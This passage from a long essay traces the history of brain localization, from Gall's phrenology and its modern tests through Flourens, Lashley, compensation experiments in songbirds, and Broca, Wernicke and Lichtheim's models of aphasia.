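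They then found Biobank questions that could serve as proxies for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties. The number of sexual partners stood for the instinct of propagation, the number of cars in the household for the sense of property, and the amount of beef in the diet for the carnivorous instinct. They dropped about half the measures, mostly occupations such as poet or banker, because each applied to too few people. For each remaining measure, they tested whether it was associated with curvature at each point, controlling for age and sex.

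After correction for the number of tests, no measure was related to the shape of the head at any point. Without that correction, about 2,000 of the 40,962 points would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance for every faculty. The uncorrected map for sexual partners did show a patch on the forehead, which the study named the "frontal horn", but phrenologists had put that faculty at the back of the head. Gall made no such correction when he felt for bumps, so he would easily have found apparent organs by chance.

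The team also checked whether the scalp follows the brain beneath it by comparing the scalp's curvature with a measure of how much folded cortex, the brain's outer layer, lay under each point. Folding explained at most a few per cent of the variation in curvature, and the strongest relation was around the face, where it was probably an artefact.

This is very strong evidence against using the skull to measure the brain, especially the comparison of scalp and cortex, which doesn't depend on the choice of questions. It is much weaker evidence about the faculties. Eating beef is a poor measure of destructiveness, so the missing correlation could be due to the measure. The team also chose not to compare the traits with the shape of the brain itself, because neuroscientists already accept many such relationships.

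Gall's assumption about size has also held up better than his assumption about skulls. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cites a study which found that London taxi drivers have a larger rear hippocampus, a region important for navigation. This partly supports Gall, though he believed that the organs differ in size from birth, and the drivers' difference seems to grow with years on the job.

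### Better instruments for the wrong list

Gall used the skull to measure the brain, a mistake that a scanner would have fixed. He also divided the mind into the wrong activities. If a scientist assigns a correctly defined operation to the wrong part of the brain, better measurements can find the part that performs it, but if the operation itself is wrongly defined, no part performs it alone.

Gall's faculties were mostly kinds of behaviour that stand out in people. Whether someone steals depends on their desires, fears, hunger, and beliefs about being caught, but a "sense of property" puts all of these under one name. Flourens complained that such a faculty is only the name of the fact it is supposed to explain. Young adds that explaining a woman's love for her children by a strong faculty of love of offspring is like explaining that opium brings sleep by its sleep-inducing power. Gall also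 grouped things that have little in common, tracing human pride to the same faculty that leads some animals to live at high altitudes.

In 2010 the psychologist Russell Poldrack imagined phrenologists with a modern brain scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood flow that accompany nerve cell activity. Typically, researchers scan people during two tasks that are meant to differ in one mental operation, then subtract one image from the other. They choose the tasks based on a list of mental operations they already have, so phrenologists would have used their own list.

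Phrenologists could have found apparent support for their faculties in modern brain imaging. Parker Jones and colleagues reproduce some of the matches that Poldrack found between Gall's faculties and published imaging studies. A phrenologist could place the instinct of propagation in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, because looking at a romantic partner activates them. Vanity could go in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, which is activated when people judge themselves rather than others. The sense of number could go in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, where activity is associated with arithmetic skill.

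These matches show only that a region takes part in a task involving something like one of Gall's faculties. The region may take part in many other tasks, so the matches don't vindicate Gall. In a later review, Poldrack (2016) lists establishing specificity among the main difficulties of drawing inferences from imaging. Suppose a region is active in 90 per cent of tasks that involve vanity and in 30 per cent of other tasks, and that one task in ten involves vanity. In 100 tasks, the region will be active in 9 that involve vanity and 27 that don't, so a researcher who sees it active should put the chance that the task involves vanity at 9 in 36, or one in four. A researcher who tested only tasks that involve vanity would not find the other 27.

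The thought experiment gives good reason to think that better pictures alone would not have corrected Gall's list of faculties. They would have replaced vague bumps with precise locations and made the faculties look more real. Scanning people during many different tasks would have tested the list by showing whether any region was active only when people used the faculty assigned to it.

### What survived of the doctrine

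Historians who defend Gall usually defend the questions he asked. Young credits him with turning psychology from a branch of the theory of knowledge into a study of living creatures in their surroundings. Even Flourens, who attacked almost everything else in the doctrine, conceded that Gall had understood better than anyone before him how important it was that the brain alone is the seat of the mind, and had set out to demonstrate it. Brain researchers later studied many of the same topics as Gall, including maternal behaviour, language and numerical ability, though Young warns that a detailed list of matches would be little more than a pun.

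The critics were also wrong to reject the idea that the brain has specialized parts. A reviewer who called phrenology quackery in 1815 objected to both the bumps and specialization. His argument against specialization was that people had lost pieces from nearly every region of the brain without any change in their minds. His contempt for the bumps was reasonable, but it was not a good reason to reject specialization, which became central to neuroscience.

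In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor took up Gall's idea that mental faculties differ in the subject matter they handle. Most psychologists had studied faculties such as memory and attention, which work on any subject. Fodor argued that the mind also has *modules*, each dealing with one kind of information, such as speech or visual shape. A module works fast and automatically, and the rest of the mind can't interfere with it. For example, one line can still look longer than another when you know they are the same length, because that knowledge doesn't reach the module.

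Fodor revived the general form of Gall's faculties but almost none of the list. He confined modules to the senses and language, and he thought they supply information to reasoning and do not produce character or conduct. This leaves out poetic talent, benevolence and most of what Gall cared about. Fodor was also deeply pessimistic about explaining reasoning in terms of modules. He shared Gall's weakness of working out the functions first and looking to the brain afterwards, if at all, so anatomical findings had little chance to change how either man divided the mind.

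### The new phrenology

William Uttal called brain imaging a new phrenology, objecting to the division of the mind into parts. He conjectured that mental operations have no separate regions, partly because he was unsure what words like "attention" refer to. The New Atlantis' *The Limits of Neuro-Talk* (2008) quotes him comparing attention to the whiteness of a golf ball, which can't be removed and put somewhere else. In his view, many of the components that psychologists try to locate may likewise be properties of a single, undivided mind.

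The essay calls this a little unfair, because nobody in imaging thinks that attention is a substance, only that it is a function some region carries out. But it argues that the criticism still has force, because a function, like a property, can need a whole system. That is true, but it is an objection only to direct localization, since a function that needs a whole system can still be divided among several regions.

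Scientific American reported similar objections from other critics, who said that fMRI measures nerve activity only indirectly and emphasizes active spots when the communication between regions matters most. Defenders can point out that imaging, unlike Gall's method, can produce results that count against a theory of the mind. For example, a region that responds reliably to only one of two tasks is evidence against a theory that both use the same operation. Bechtel's reply to Uttal, that researchers improve their divisions by proposing crude ones and revising them, depends on such results.

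Uttal's doubt about the categories is harder to answer. *The morphospace of the brain-cognition organisation* (2024) observes that the standard picture of cognition rests on theories and experiments that are "recursively validated". For example, psychologists design a task to isolate working memory, a brain region responds, and they take the response as evidence that working memory is a distinct faculty. The paper also notes overlap in the activity researchers find for working memory, spatial attention and language.

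Some researchers have tried to check or derive the categories from large collections of data. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) combined 30 studies, covering 837 participants, 196 experimental conditions and almost 7,000 maps of brain activity. A program learned to infer from a map which mental operations the task involved. This can expose a bad category, because if no program can tell two operations apart from their maps, there is less reason to think the brain separates them. But the program could only select from a list of operations that psychologists had already written, so it could not identify new ones.

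The other approach, which Poldrack's review also covers, starts without labels and looks for a small number of hidden patterns that combine to produce all the maps. These patterns may not match any existing word in psychology, as we would hope if the present list is wrong. They still depend on which tasks people did in the scanner, so scans that include no music will not yield a pattern for music. Gall similarly looked for thieves and musicians and found faculties of theft and music.

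## Flourens and Lashley: experiments against localization

Pierre Flourens, the French physiologist who dismissed Gall's faculties as mere names, also tried to disprove them by experiment. In the 1820s he cut away parts of the brains of living frogs, birds and mammals and observed what the animals could no longer do. He concluded that the cerebral hemispheres, the two large masses at the top of the brain, act as a single organ. A century later the American psychologist Karl Lashley reached a similar conclusion about how rats learn mazes. Views of this kind are called *holism*.

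### What Flourens cut and what came back

Earlier investigators had pricked or squeezed the brain without knowing how far the damage went. According to Young, Flourens exposed one part at a time, tried to remove all of it, and took care to limit bleeding. He chose young animals and waited for the effects of the operation itself to wear off before drawing conclusions.

He began by testing some of Gall's claims. Gall had placed the reproductive drive in the cerebellum, so Flourens cut away the cerebellum of a young dog in deeper and deeper slices. In his description, quoted in W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*, the dog staggered in zigzags, fell back when it tried to advance, and turned left when it wanted to go right. It kept its senses and intelligence, and lost only the ability to coordinate its movements. Flourens also assigned breathing and other vital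 functions to the medulla, at the base of the brain. Young credits him with the first experimental demonstration that different parts of the brain have different functions. Flourens denied localization only within the cerebral hemispheres.

Flourens based his denial of localization mainly on experiments with birds. He removed a pigeon's hemispheres layer by layer, and its sight weakened with each cut. Tizard, in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, quotes his report that when the pigeon lost its sight entirely, it also lost its hearing and all its other faculties. If he stopped early enough, all the lost functions returned together. If he cut further, they returned imperfectly, and beyond another limit they never returned.

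Flourens kept one hen alive for months after removing both hemispheres. He starved it for up to three days and then put its beak into grain, but it did not eat. When he put sand in its mouth, it swallowed it as it did grain. He concluded that the hen had lost perception, judgement, memory and will, and that these were one faculty with one seat.

Some of Flourens's own results did not fit his conclusions. Removing one hemisphere blinded the opposite eye but left the animal's intelligence intact, so an animal could lose part of one sense and keep its other faculties. He also knew that damage to one side of the brain weakens the opposite side of the body, which the French surgeon François Pourfour du Petit had shown in dogs a century earlier. Flourens still insisted that the hemispheres do not produce movement.

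### Why the removals misled him

Gall immediately saw a flaw in Flourens's slicing. If the hemispheres contained ten organs side by side, shaving a tenth off the top would remove a tenth of each, and all ten functions would weaken together, as they would if there were only one organ. Buchner's later tests on whole yeast juice had the same weakness.

Gall's objection does not cover everything Flourens reported. In a passage that the neurologist David Ferrier translated in *The Croonian Lectures on Cerebral Localisation* (1890), Flourens wrote that he could remove a considerable portion of the hemispheres from the front, the back, above or the side without destroying any function. If the hemispheres had specialized parts, an animal that lost only the front should have lost a particular function.

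Flourens might not have noticed such a loss, because his tests of behaviour were crude. Young calls the method only half experimental, since Flourens controlled the surgery carefully but then just watched the animal. He judged that an animal could not see if it knocked against everything in its way, and could not taste if no flavour attracted or repelled it. He would have counted a pigeon as seeing normally if it could steer round a chair, even if it could no longer tell grain from gravel by sight.

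He also worked mainly with birds, which have little or no cortex devoted to movement, and applied his conclusions to people. Ferrier collected later experiments showing that simpler animals can do a lot without hemispheres. Bony fish without them chased worms but rejected string of the same size. Frogs without them buried themselves at the start of winter and caught flies in summer. Ferrier concluded that fish, frogs and pigeons organize much of this behaviour in lower parts of the nervous system, and that monkeys and humans do so least. Removing part of a frog's hemispheres therefore reveals little about how functions are divided within the human brain.

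The same findings suggest that Flourens often damaged more than he intended. One of his frogs, blind in one eye after losing a hemisphere, bumped into an obstacle on its blind side and then learned to avoid it. After Flourens removed the other hemisphere, it threw itself against the obstacle twenty times, which he took as proof that the hemispheres hold memory. But a frog that loses its hemispheres in a clean operation is hardly disabled, so Tizard argues that this frog must have had much wider injuries. Infection and swelling would have spread the damage in other animals too.

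Some of these questions remained in dispute even after surgery improved. The physiologist Hermann Munk found that pigeons were totally blind if he removed every trace of the hemispheres, and he blamed contrary reports on leftover tissue. Schrader then described two pigeons that flew from one place to another and landed securely, although a pathologist found no cortex left in their brains.

Flourens took recovery as evidence that any large enough part of the hemispheres can perform all their functions. But an animal may also improve because swelling has gone down, because lower centres can do the task unaided, or because the removed part was never needed for the task. Flourens could not distinguish these explanations by watching animals recover.

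Flourens's doctrine remained orthodox for more than forty years. Tizard attributes this partly to the crude techniques of the time and partly to philosophy. Most scholars believed that the mind was a single immaterial substance that acted through the brain, and a brain without divisions suited that belief. Flourens shared this belief and dedicated his book against phrenology to the memory of Descartes.

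### A dog and a monkey in London

By 1881 Ferrier, Munk and others had mapped centres for movement and the senses on the cortex, encouraged by the discovery that a weak electric current applied to parts of a dog's cortex moves its limbs. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz rejected the maps in principle, denying that the cortex has separate centres for special functions. That year he and Ferrier both presented their research at the International Medical Congress in London. *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory* (Tyler and Malessa, 2000) describes the audience as 3,000 of the world's leading medical figures.

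Goltz showed a dog that had lost much of both hemispheres but seemed only slightly clumsy. Ferrier showed two macaque monkeys. One was paralysed on its right side after he had burned away its left motor area, and the other appeared to be deaf. Art and Medicine's *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain* repeats a surgeon's recollection that the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot looked at the paralysed monkey and said, "C'est un malade!" ("It's a patient!").

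Physiologists then carefully examined the brains of the dog and a monkey, but woodcuts in the preliminary report showed a thick mass of scar tissue in the dog's brain as healthy cortex, which made the injury look smaller than it was. Ferrier still maintained in 1890 that Goltz had not completely destroyed a single specific centre in any of his dogs. Ferrier was not a neutral judge, but his objection matters because a partly destroyed centre may still work.

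Goltz and Ferrier disagreed about what Goltz's most heavily damaged dogs showed. The brain of one weighed 13 drachms, about a seventh of the normal 90. The dog could walk, woke at a loud sound, and steered round obstacles unless Goltz blindfolded it. But it could find food only in the usual corner of its cage, would eat wood as readily as bone, and paid no attention to people or other dogs. Goltz used these dogs to argue against separate centres, since no single sense or movement had disappeared. Ferrier pointed out that the surviving abilities were ones that simpler animals keep with no hemispheres at all, so they were not evidence of how the hemispheres divide their work.

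Ferrier had the better argument. Goltz denied that any part of the cortex has a special function, and one clear exception, such as Ferrier's monkey, is enough to refute that claim. A dog that walks without most of its cortex doesn't refute the claim that some cortical areas have special functions, because other parts of its nervous system may control its walking.

Experiments on monkeys did not confirm all the centres on the maps, however. Ferrier had mistakenly placed vision in the angular gyrus, probably because his operations there cut the fibres that carry visual signals to the back of the brain. He also disagreed with Munk and another physiologist, Eduard Hitzig, about the location of touch. Tizard thinks an impartial observer of these disputes might reasonably have sided with Goltz.

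### Lashley's rats

Nineteenth-century experimenters seldom recorded how many animals they used, exactly what they had removed, or how they judged the change in behaviour. The American psychologist Shepherd Franz did much better in 1907. He trained cats and monkeys to escape from a puzzle box, removed parts of both frontal lobes, and tested them again. They had lost the skill but relearned it in about as many trials as it had first taken. In control operations, he removed one frontal lobe or a different part of the brain.

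According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, Lashley trained rats on a maze and another simple task, Franz operated on them, and in 1917 the two men reported little evidence of localization. Lashley then learned to do the surgery and ran a much larger series of experiments, which he published in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929).

In the maze experiments Tizard describes, Lashley ran fifty rats through mazes before and after he destroyed part of their cortex, and examined their brains after death to estimate the size of each injury. The rats' performance fell roughly in proportion to the amount of cortex lost. Injuries of the same size did equal harm whichever main region they were in.

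Lashley drew two principles from these results. *Mass action* means that the more cortex a rat has available, the faster and more accurately it learns. *Equipotentiality* means that no part of the cortex is more important than another for learning the maze. Lesion size mattered most on difficult mazes, according to *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*. He held that only the more complex functions have no particular location. A rat's ability to tell bright from dim did depend on location, since only damage to the visual cortex disturbed it.

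The psychologist Walter Hunter and the physiologist Ivan Pavlov thought the maze itself could explain the result. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If each sense has its own region of cortex, any injury will take away some of the rat's cues, and a bigger injury will take away more.

A small calculation shows how far this idea goes. Suppose a rat has four senses, each using a quarter of the cortex and each supplying the cue at a quarter of a maze's *n* turns. Suppose also that destroying part of a region removes the same share of its cues, and that a rat without a cue guesses and is wrong half the time. If an injury destroys a share *p* of the cortex, the rat guesses at *pn* turns, so on average

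errors per run = *pn*/2

In a maze with eight turns, an imaginary rat makes one error per run after losing any quarter of its cortex and two after losing any half. In a maze with sixteen turns, the same injuries cause twice as many errors. The rat therefore shows mass action, equipotentiality and a larger effect on longer mazes, although every part of its cortex is strictly specialized. Like Lashley's rats, it would also fail a brightness test only after damage to the visual region.

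Lashley tried to rule this out. He removed rats' eyes, or cut the spinal pathways that carry the sense of movement, and found that the rats learned the maze as well as before. If sight contributes nothing to learning the maze, losing the visual cortex should not impair it. But other experimenters found that cutting those spinal pathways has little effect even on behaviour that depends on the sense of movement, so Lashley's operation may not have removed that sense.

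A more direct test is to damage the visual cortex of rats that aren't using their eyes. Finley removed about 10 per cent of the cortex, all from within the visual area, and the rats learned mazes in the dark as well as normal rats did. Pickett trained blind rats in a maze and found that they lost some of the habit after damage to the front of the cortex but little after damage to the visual area. Both results favour Hunter and Pavlov. Finley's is the weaker evidence, because mass action also predicts only a small loss from a small injury. Tizard considered the evidence too conflicting to settle the matter.

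The same observation had already led to opposite theories before Lashley. In 1890 Munk reported, much as Flourens had, that damage anywhere in the cortex impairs intelligence, and that larger damage impairs it more. But Munk thought intelligence depends on a great many images, each stored in its own place. Tizard traces such differences in interpretation to what each investigator already believed about the mind. Munk's generation thought complex ideas are associations of simple ones, whereas Lashley drew on the Gestalt psychologists, who held that a whole can determine how its parts behave.

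### How a brain makes up for a loss

Compensation can make localized functions appear unlocalized. In monkeys, an area at the front of the brain and another in the midbrain can each trigger the quick eye movements that shift the gaze. *Methods matter*, a guide to interference techniques, reports that a monkey recovers from the permanent loss of either area but has lasting difficulty if it loses both. An experimenter who destroyed one area per monkey might conclude that neither matters. Breeders had the same trouble with the several genes for red wheat grain.

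Equipotentiality can mean either that the intact brain uses all its parts in the same way or that one part can take over from another after an injury. Lashley's lesion experiments directly tested only what a damaged brain can do.

Silencing a region briefly seems to leave the rest of the brain no time to adjust, but it can mislead in the other direction. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared the two methods in zebra finches, whose males each sing a fixed courtship song. They studied Nif, a region that sends signals to HVC, which is essential for song and seems to control its timing.

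They destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. Two days after surgery, the birds began singing again, and their songs were much the same as before. In another five birds, they silenced Nif with muscimol, a drug that suppresses nerve cells. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but produced a shapeless babble like that of a young bird starting to learn, or of an adult that has lost HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the babble was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

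Taken alone, the silencing experiments would have suggested that Nif produces the song, and the destruction experiments that it plays no part. To find out why the results differed, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side. Four of the eleven operations destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif. In those birds, activity in HVC fell sharply at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang normally. The timing of HVC's activity recovered mostly at night, so the birds had not simply relearned the song by practising.

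The team simulated HVC as a chain of nerve cells, each setting off the next with some input from Nif. Without that input, the signal slowed and often died out. When the simulated cells became easier to excite, to compensate, the signal reached the end again. Most likely, Nif helps keep HVC excitable enough to work, and HVC can adjust within days to the loss of Nif. Neuroscientists call such a role *permissive*, in contrast to an *instructive* role, in which a region supplies the information that shapes the behaviour.

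The result was similar in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug ruined their performance, but rats with the same part permanently destroyed still did well when tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat that underwent both procedures failed under the drug but performed normally 10 days after the lesion.

Not every recovery has this explanation. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* observes that an animal may recover because the destroyed area was never directly involved, or because another area has taken over. The finches' recovery suggests the first explanation, since each bird regained its own song without practice. In the monkeys, another area took over eye movements. Even rapid silencing does not always prevent a takeover. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes a study in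 which researchers silenced the memory cells that had been active in a place where mice received cocaine, and a different set of cells, quiet until then, immediately became active.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by both silencing and destroying a region, removing possible substitutes together, and recording from downstream regions during these interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the finch result with similar compensation in language models.

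### Whether holists settled for description

Bechtel and Richardson discuss Flourens among those who rejected mechanism, and they criticize such people for describing what a system does without explaining how. The criticism fits Flourens, because his claim that the hemispheres perceive and judge with a single faculty doesn't explain how they do either. Flourens had made much the same complaint about Gall's faculties. Ferrier made it about Goltz's side of the dispute, arguing that attributing a dog's defects to a loss of intelligence was "merely restating the facts".

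The charge applies less well to Lashley. He tentatively suggested a physical process, in which stimuli set up differences in electrical potential across the cortex that influence which movement follows. This suggestion led to little. Mass action itself is a description, but a quantitative one that any explanation has to account for, like Harden and Young's rule relating phosphate to carbon dioxide.

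Direct localization often explains no more than Lashley's conclusion does. Tizard complains that many mid-twentieth-century researchers found that a lesion in some place produced a symptom, named the trait that the symptom seemed to represent, and assigned the trait to that place. But a localizer has an obvious next experiment, which is to look inside the region or compare it with its neighbours. Lashley's conclusion suggested fewer experiments, and researchers largely went on studying the effects of smaller and smaller lesions.

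Holists were right that large parts of the brain take part in most mental activities, and that damage in one place changes what happens elsewhere. Flourens exaggerated when he wrote in 1824 that exciting one point of the nervous system excites all the others, but the finches show how far a local disturbance can reach. The holists' mistake was to conclude that the parts have no distinct functions. *Getting over Atomism* criticizes such "holist inferences", which conclude that because a system's parts interact, any attempt to divide its functions among them must fail. Nif and HVC interact so strongly that silencing one disrupts the other, yet their roles differ, since a finch that loses Nif sings its own song again within days, while one that loses HVC babbles.

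## Broca, Wernicke and the language centres

Speech made a good test of holism, because a person can suddenly lose it while the rest of the mind seems intact. Gall had placed language behind the eyes. The Paris physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud gave up measuring skulls but still placed speech in the frontal lobes. Levelt (2016), in *Localism versus holism*, recounts that in 1848 Bouillaud offered 500 francs for any case that contradicted him, and nobody claimed the money. In April 1861 his son-in-law, Ernest Auburtin, told the Anthropological Society of Paris that he would abandon the theory if the autopsy of a certain speechless patient did not show damage mainly in the frontal lobes.

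Paul Broca, the society's founder and a former student of Flourens, had doubts about the theory. A few days after Auburtin's speech, a dying man who had not spoken for 21 years arrived in Broca's ward.

### The man who said "tan"

The patient, Leborgne, had made hat forms until he lost his speech at about thirty. He answered every question with the syllable "tan", usually said twice, and gestured with his left hand because his right side was paralysed. When people failed to understand him, he sometimes became angry enough to swear. Broca asked how long he had been in the hospital, and Leborgne correctly indicated 21 years by opening his hand four times and then holding up one finger. He could tell the time from a watch, and he pointed to his tongue, right arm and right leg to show the order in which they had failed. But he also claimed, falsely, to have children, and Broca concluded that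 his mind had declined, though not nearly enough to explain his loss of speech.

Broca concluded that such patients had lost the ability to coordinate the movements that make up syllables, which he called the faculty of articulate language. He named its loss *aphemia*. The patients understood speech, and those who could write and had the use of their hands could put their ideas on paper, so they still had the general faculty of language, the ability to connect ideas with signs. Leborgne moved his tongue freely and his voice sounded natural, so his muscles weren't at fault. Broca wasn't sure whether the lost faculty was a kind of memory, like the one a child builds up by practising sounds, or only fine control of the muscles, but he thought memory more likely. He also wrote that the greatest obstacle to localizing functions in the brain was that the functions themselves had been poorly analysed.

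Leborgne died six days after reaching the ward. Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left side of the brain. The disease had destroyed much of the second frontal convolution and the back half of the third, which is the lowest of three long folds in the frontal lobe. It had also destroyed the insula, a patch of cortex hidden beneath these folds, and parts of the temporal lobe and the striatum, which lies deep inside the brain. The whole brain weighed 987 grams, almost 400 less than average.

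Broca had to infer from this damage where the disease had begun. For ten years Leborgne's only symptom was the loss of speech, and then his right arm and leg gradually failed. The tissue around the cavity was softest on the frontal side, and the third convolution had lost the most. Broca therefore argued that the disease had started there, had caused the aphemia while still confined to the frontal lobe, and had paralysed the limbs when it reached the striatum. The argument is ingenious, but it depends on inferring the state of the brain two decades earlier from what was left of it.

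Broca called it extremely probable that articulate speech depends on the frontal lobes. He thought it might depend specifically on the second or third convolution, but said that nobody could yet know, because earlier reports hadn't recorded which folds were damaged.

Later that year he examined Lelong, an 84-year-old man who had suffered a stroke a year before and could say only five words: "oui", "non", "toujours", "tois" (for *trois*, "three", which he used for every number) and "Lelo", for his own name. The lesion was much smaller than Leborgne's but in the same place. Broca wrote that the third convolution, and perhaps the second, seemed indispensable to articulate speech. But that year he also attributed the exact match in location to "pure coincidence", and in 1863 he still declined to draw a conclusion from six more cases.

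Levelt takes these remarks to show that Broca discovered no speech area in 1861 and that most textbooks are wrong. That goes a little too far, since Broca could think the fold indispensable and still think it a coincidence that two strokes hit the same spot within it. But Levelt is right that Broca was mainly testing whether the cortex has specialized parts at all. Broca committed himself to a speech area only in June 1865, when he also noted that the damage is usually on the left. Seven weeks earlier Gustave Dax, a provincial doctor, had published the same observation, which his father Marc had written up in 1836.

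Bechtel observes that many readers took Broca to have localized language in general. Broca did not treat language as a single function, and by 1869, according to *A key text in the history of acquired language disorders*, he was relating several speech disorders to four elements of language. The diagnosis neurologists named after him also broadened. "Broca's aphasia" now includes trouble finding words, repeating them and understanding complicated grammar, in writing as well as speech, though Broca had claimed none of this for the third convolution. His cautious direct localization became a bold one as more abilities were assigned to the same place.

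### Wernicke's two centres and the path between them

In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with nearly the opposite trouble. They talked fluently but often used the wrong words, and they could not understand what people said to them. He traced the disorder to the first temporal convolution, close to where signals from the ear reach the cortex.

In his review *Recent Works on Aphasia* (1885–86), Wernicke restates the model he built on this finding. In this model, a child first learns to understand speech, storing "images" of how words sound in one centre. The child then learns to speak by imitation, storing images of the movements in a second centre, the one Broca had found. Imitation requires a path between the two centres so that each sound can call up the right movement.

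Wernicke refused to localize anything more complex than these images. *How to house a mind inside a brain* (Harrington, 2007) presents this as his main departure from Gall and Broca, who had localized whole faculties. For Wernicke, the concept of a bell consists of memories of its sound, look and feel, stored in different parts of the cortex and linked by long use. He located neither the concept nor language in a single spot in the brain.

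This was a complex localization in which the connection between the centres had its own function, whereas only the liquid joined one enzyme to the next in Buchner's yeast juice. A stroke could destroy Wernicke's path while leaving both centres intact. He predicted that the patient would then understand speech and talk fluently but confuse words, a symptom called *paraphasia*, because the stored sounds would no longer guide the choice of movements. He named this disorder *conduction aphasia* and thought the fibres ran through the insula. In the passage quoted in HCPLive's *Did Wernicke really postulate only two language centers*, fibres from the surrounding folds converge on the insula, so his model was more than two isolated centres joined by a single path.

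### Deriving the disorders from Lichtheim's diagram

In 1885 the German physician Ludwig Lichtheim extended Wernicke's model, which covered repeating a word but not thinking of one. The diagram in *On Aphasia* has three points: A, the centre for the sounds of words; M, the centre for the movements of speech; and B, which stands for concepts. Five connections join the points to one another and to the outside world, and Lichtheim numbered each place where damage could occur.

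Each ability is a route through the diagram:

- understanding: ear → A → B
- spontaneous speech: B → M → mouth
- repetition: ear → A → M → mouth

The model assumes that damage abolishes every ability whose route passes through the damaged place. Explaining paraphasia, the confusion of words, requires one more assumption. Wernicke supposed that when a person speaks, the concept reaches the motor speech centre (M) both directly and through the auditory word centre (A), and that the route through A keeps the choice of words accurate. Any break in the route from the concept centre (B) through A to M should then cause paraphasia in a patient who can still talk.

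| Damage | Understands | Speaks spontaneously | Repeats | Confuses words | Wernicke's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M | yes | no | no | | cortical motor (Broca's) aphasia |
| 2. A | no | yes | no | yes | cortical sensory (Wernicke's) aphasia |
| 3. A to M | yes | yes | no | yes | conduction aphasia |
| 4. B to M | yes | no | yes | | transcortical motor aphasia |
| 5. M to mouth | yes | no | no | | subcortical motor aphasia |
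| 6. A to B | no | yes | yes | yes | transcortical sensory aphasia |
| 7. Ear to A | no | yes | no | no | subcortical sensory aphasia |

Rows 1 and 5 look the same on these tests. Wernicke distinguished them by assuming that in row 5 the word itself is intact and only its path to speech is blocked, so the patient should still be able to write and to show how many syllables a word has. Rows 2 and 7 differ only in whether the patient confuses words. Row 6 is the strangest, since the patient should repeat sentences correctly without understanding them.

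The diagram has no row for damage to B, because Lichtheim used that point to represent many parts of the cortex. Smith (2002), in *Lecturer's Précis*, notes that another of Lichtheim's drawings splits B into several linked centres.

The diagram predicted disorders nobody had looked for, so it could have been proved wrong. Lichtheim was said to have found a patient for each one, though only a few patients in all. When Wernicke extended the scheme to reading and writing, he expected seven more disorders by analogy. He then decided that much of the evidence contradicted one of the connections, so he removed that connection and the disorder that depended on it.

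But if a patient can have two injuries, no result on tests of understanding, spontaneous speech and repetition could count against the diagram. With each ability either kept or lost, there are seven ways to be impaired, and a single injury can produce five of them. The other two are losing all three abilities, which can result from damage to both 1 and 2, and losing understanding and spontaneous speech but not repetition, which can result from damage to both 4 and 6.

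### Freud, Marie and Head

Sigmund Freud, then a neurologist in Vienna, complained that combined lesions allowed arbitrary explanations. In *On Aphasia* (1891), he also attacked conduction aphasia, Wernicke's most distinctive prediction. Freud argued that if the path between the centres exists for repeating words, cutting it should abolish repetition and leave speech alone. Wernicke had instead predicted confused words, and had to add an assumption to get them. Freud said that nobody had ever seen a patient who spoke and understood normally but couldn't repeat words, and that nobody was likely to.

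He allowed that a patient with a cut path might still repeat a word by understanding it and then saying it, using the indirect route through B. That patient would fail only on words that meant nothing to them, such as foreign words, and nobody had tested for this.

Freud's other objection was that the diagram did not fit a common case. Patients who lose their speech often lose the ability to read as well, too often for two separate lesions to explain it. Lichtheim suggested that these patients had at first lost their understanding too, but had already recovered it. But another physician reported a man who said after recovering that he had understood people perfectly well while he could neither speak nor read.

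Freud also pointed out that healthy people confuse words when they are tired or distracted, and that the American neurologist Allen Starr, who had analysed fifty cases of sensory aphasia, found no consistent difference in the damage between patients who confused words and patients who didn't. In his book, which sold 257 copies in ten years, Freud proposed that the speech region is one continuous area of cortex. He thought the so-called centres were its corners, next to the areas for hearing and movement, and that they seemed special because injuries there have the most distinct effects.

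Neurologists have since described many patients who speak fluently and understand well but repeat badly, so Freud was wrong about repetition and Wernicke's disorder is real. But damage to cortex may explain it better than a cut path. Bradley Buchsbaum and colleagues (2011) mapped the damage in a group of such patients and found that it overlapped most in the cortex where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Healthy people use the same cortex to hold speech in mind for a few seconds.

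Meyer (1905) complained that writers on aphasia took its supposed elements for granted because they sounded plausible. In 1906 the French neurologist Pierre Marie announced that the third left frontal convolution played no special part in language. He argued that there is only one aphasia, an intellectual disorder caused by damage to Wernicke's area, and that Broca's patients had this disorder plus trouble articulating, caused by damage deeper in the brain. The Neurological Society of Paris held three meetings to settle the dispute between Marie and his main opponent, Jules Dejerine, but neither man changed his position.

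Later scans showed that Marie was right to look below the brain's surface. His claim that aphasia is a single intellectual disorder was much weaker, because a man who can count out 21 years on his fingers but say only "tan" has not lost his intellect in any ordinary sense.

The English neurologist Henry Head mocked Wernicke's followers as "diagram makers". In 1926 he wrote that there are no centres for language, only places where damage disturbs speech in a particular way. John Hughlings Jackson had made the same distinction in 1874, warning that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. His warning is sound and applies to every row of the table above. But Head offered little to replace the diagrams. In 1935 the neurologist Theodore Weisenburg and the psychologist Katharine McBride reported that people without aphasia did no better than patients on many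 of Head's tests.

### Geschwind and the cut connection

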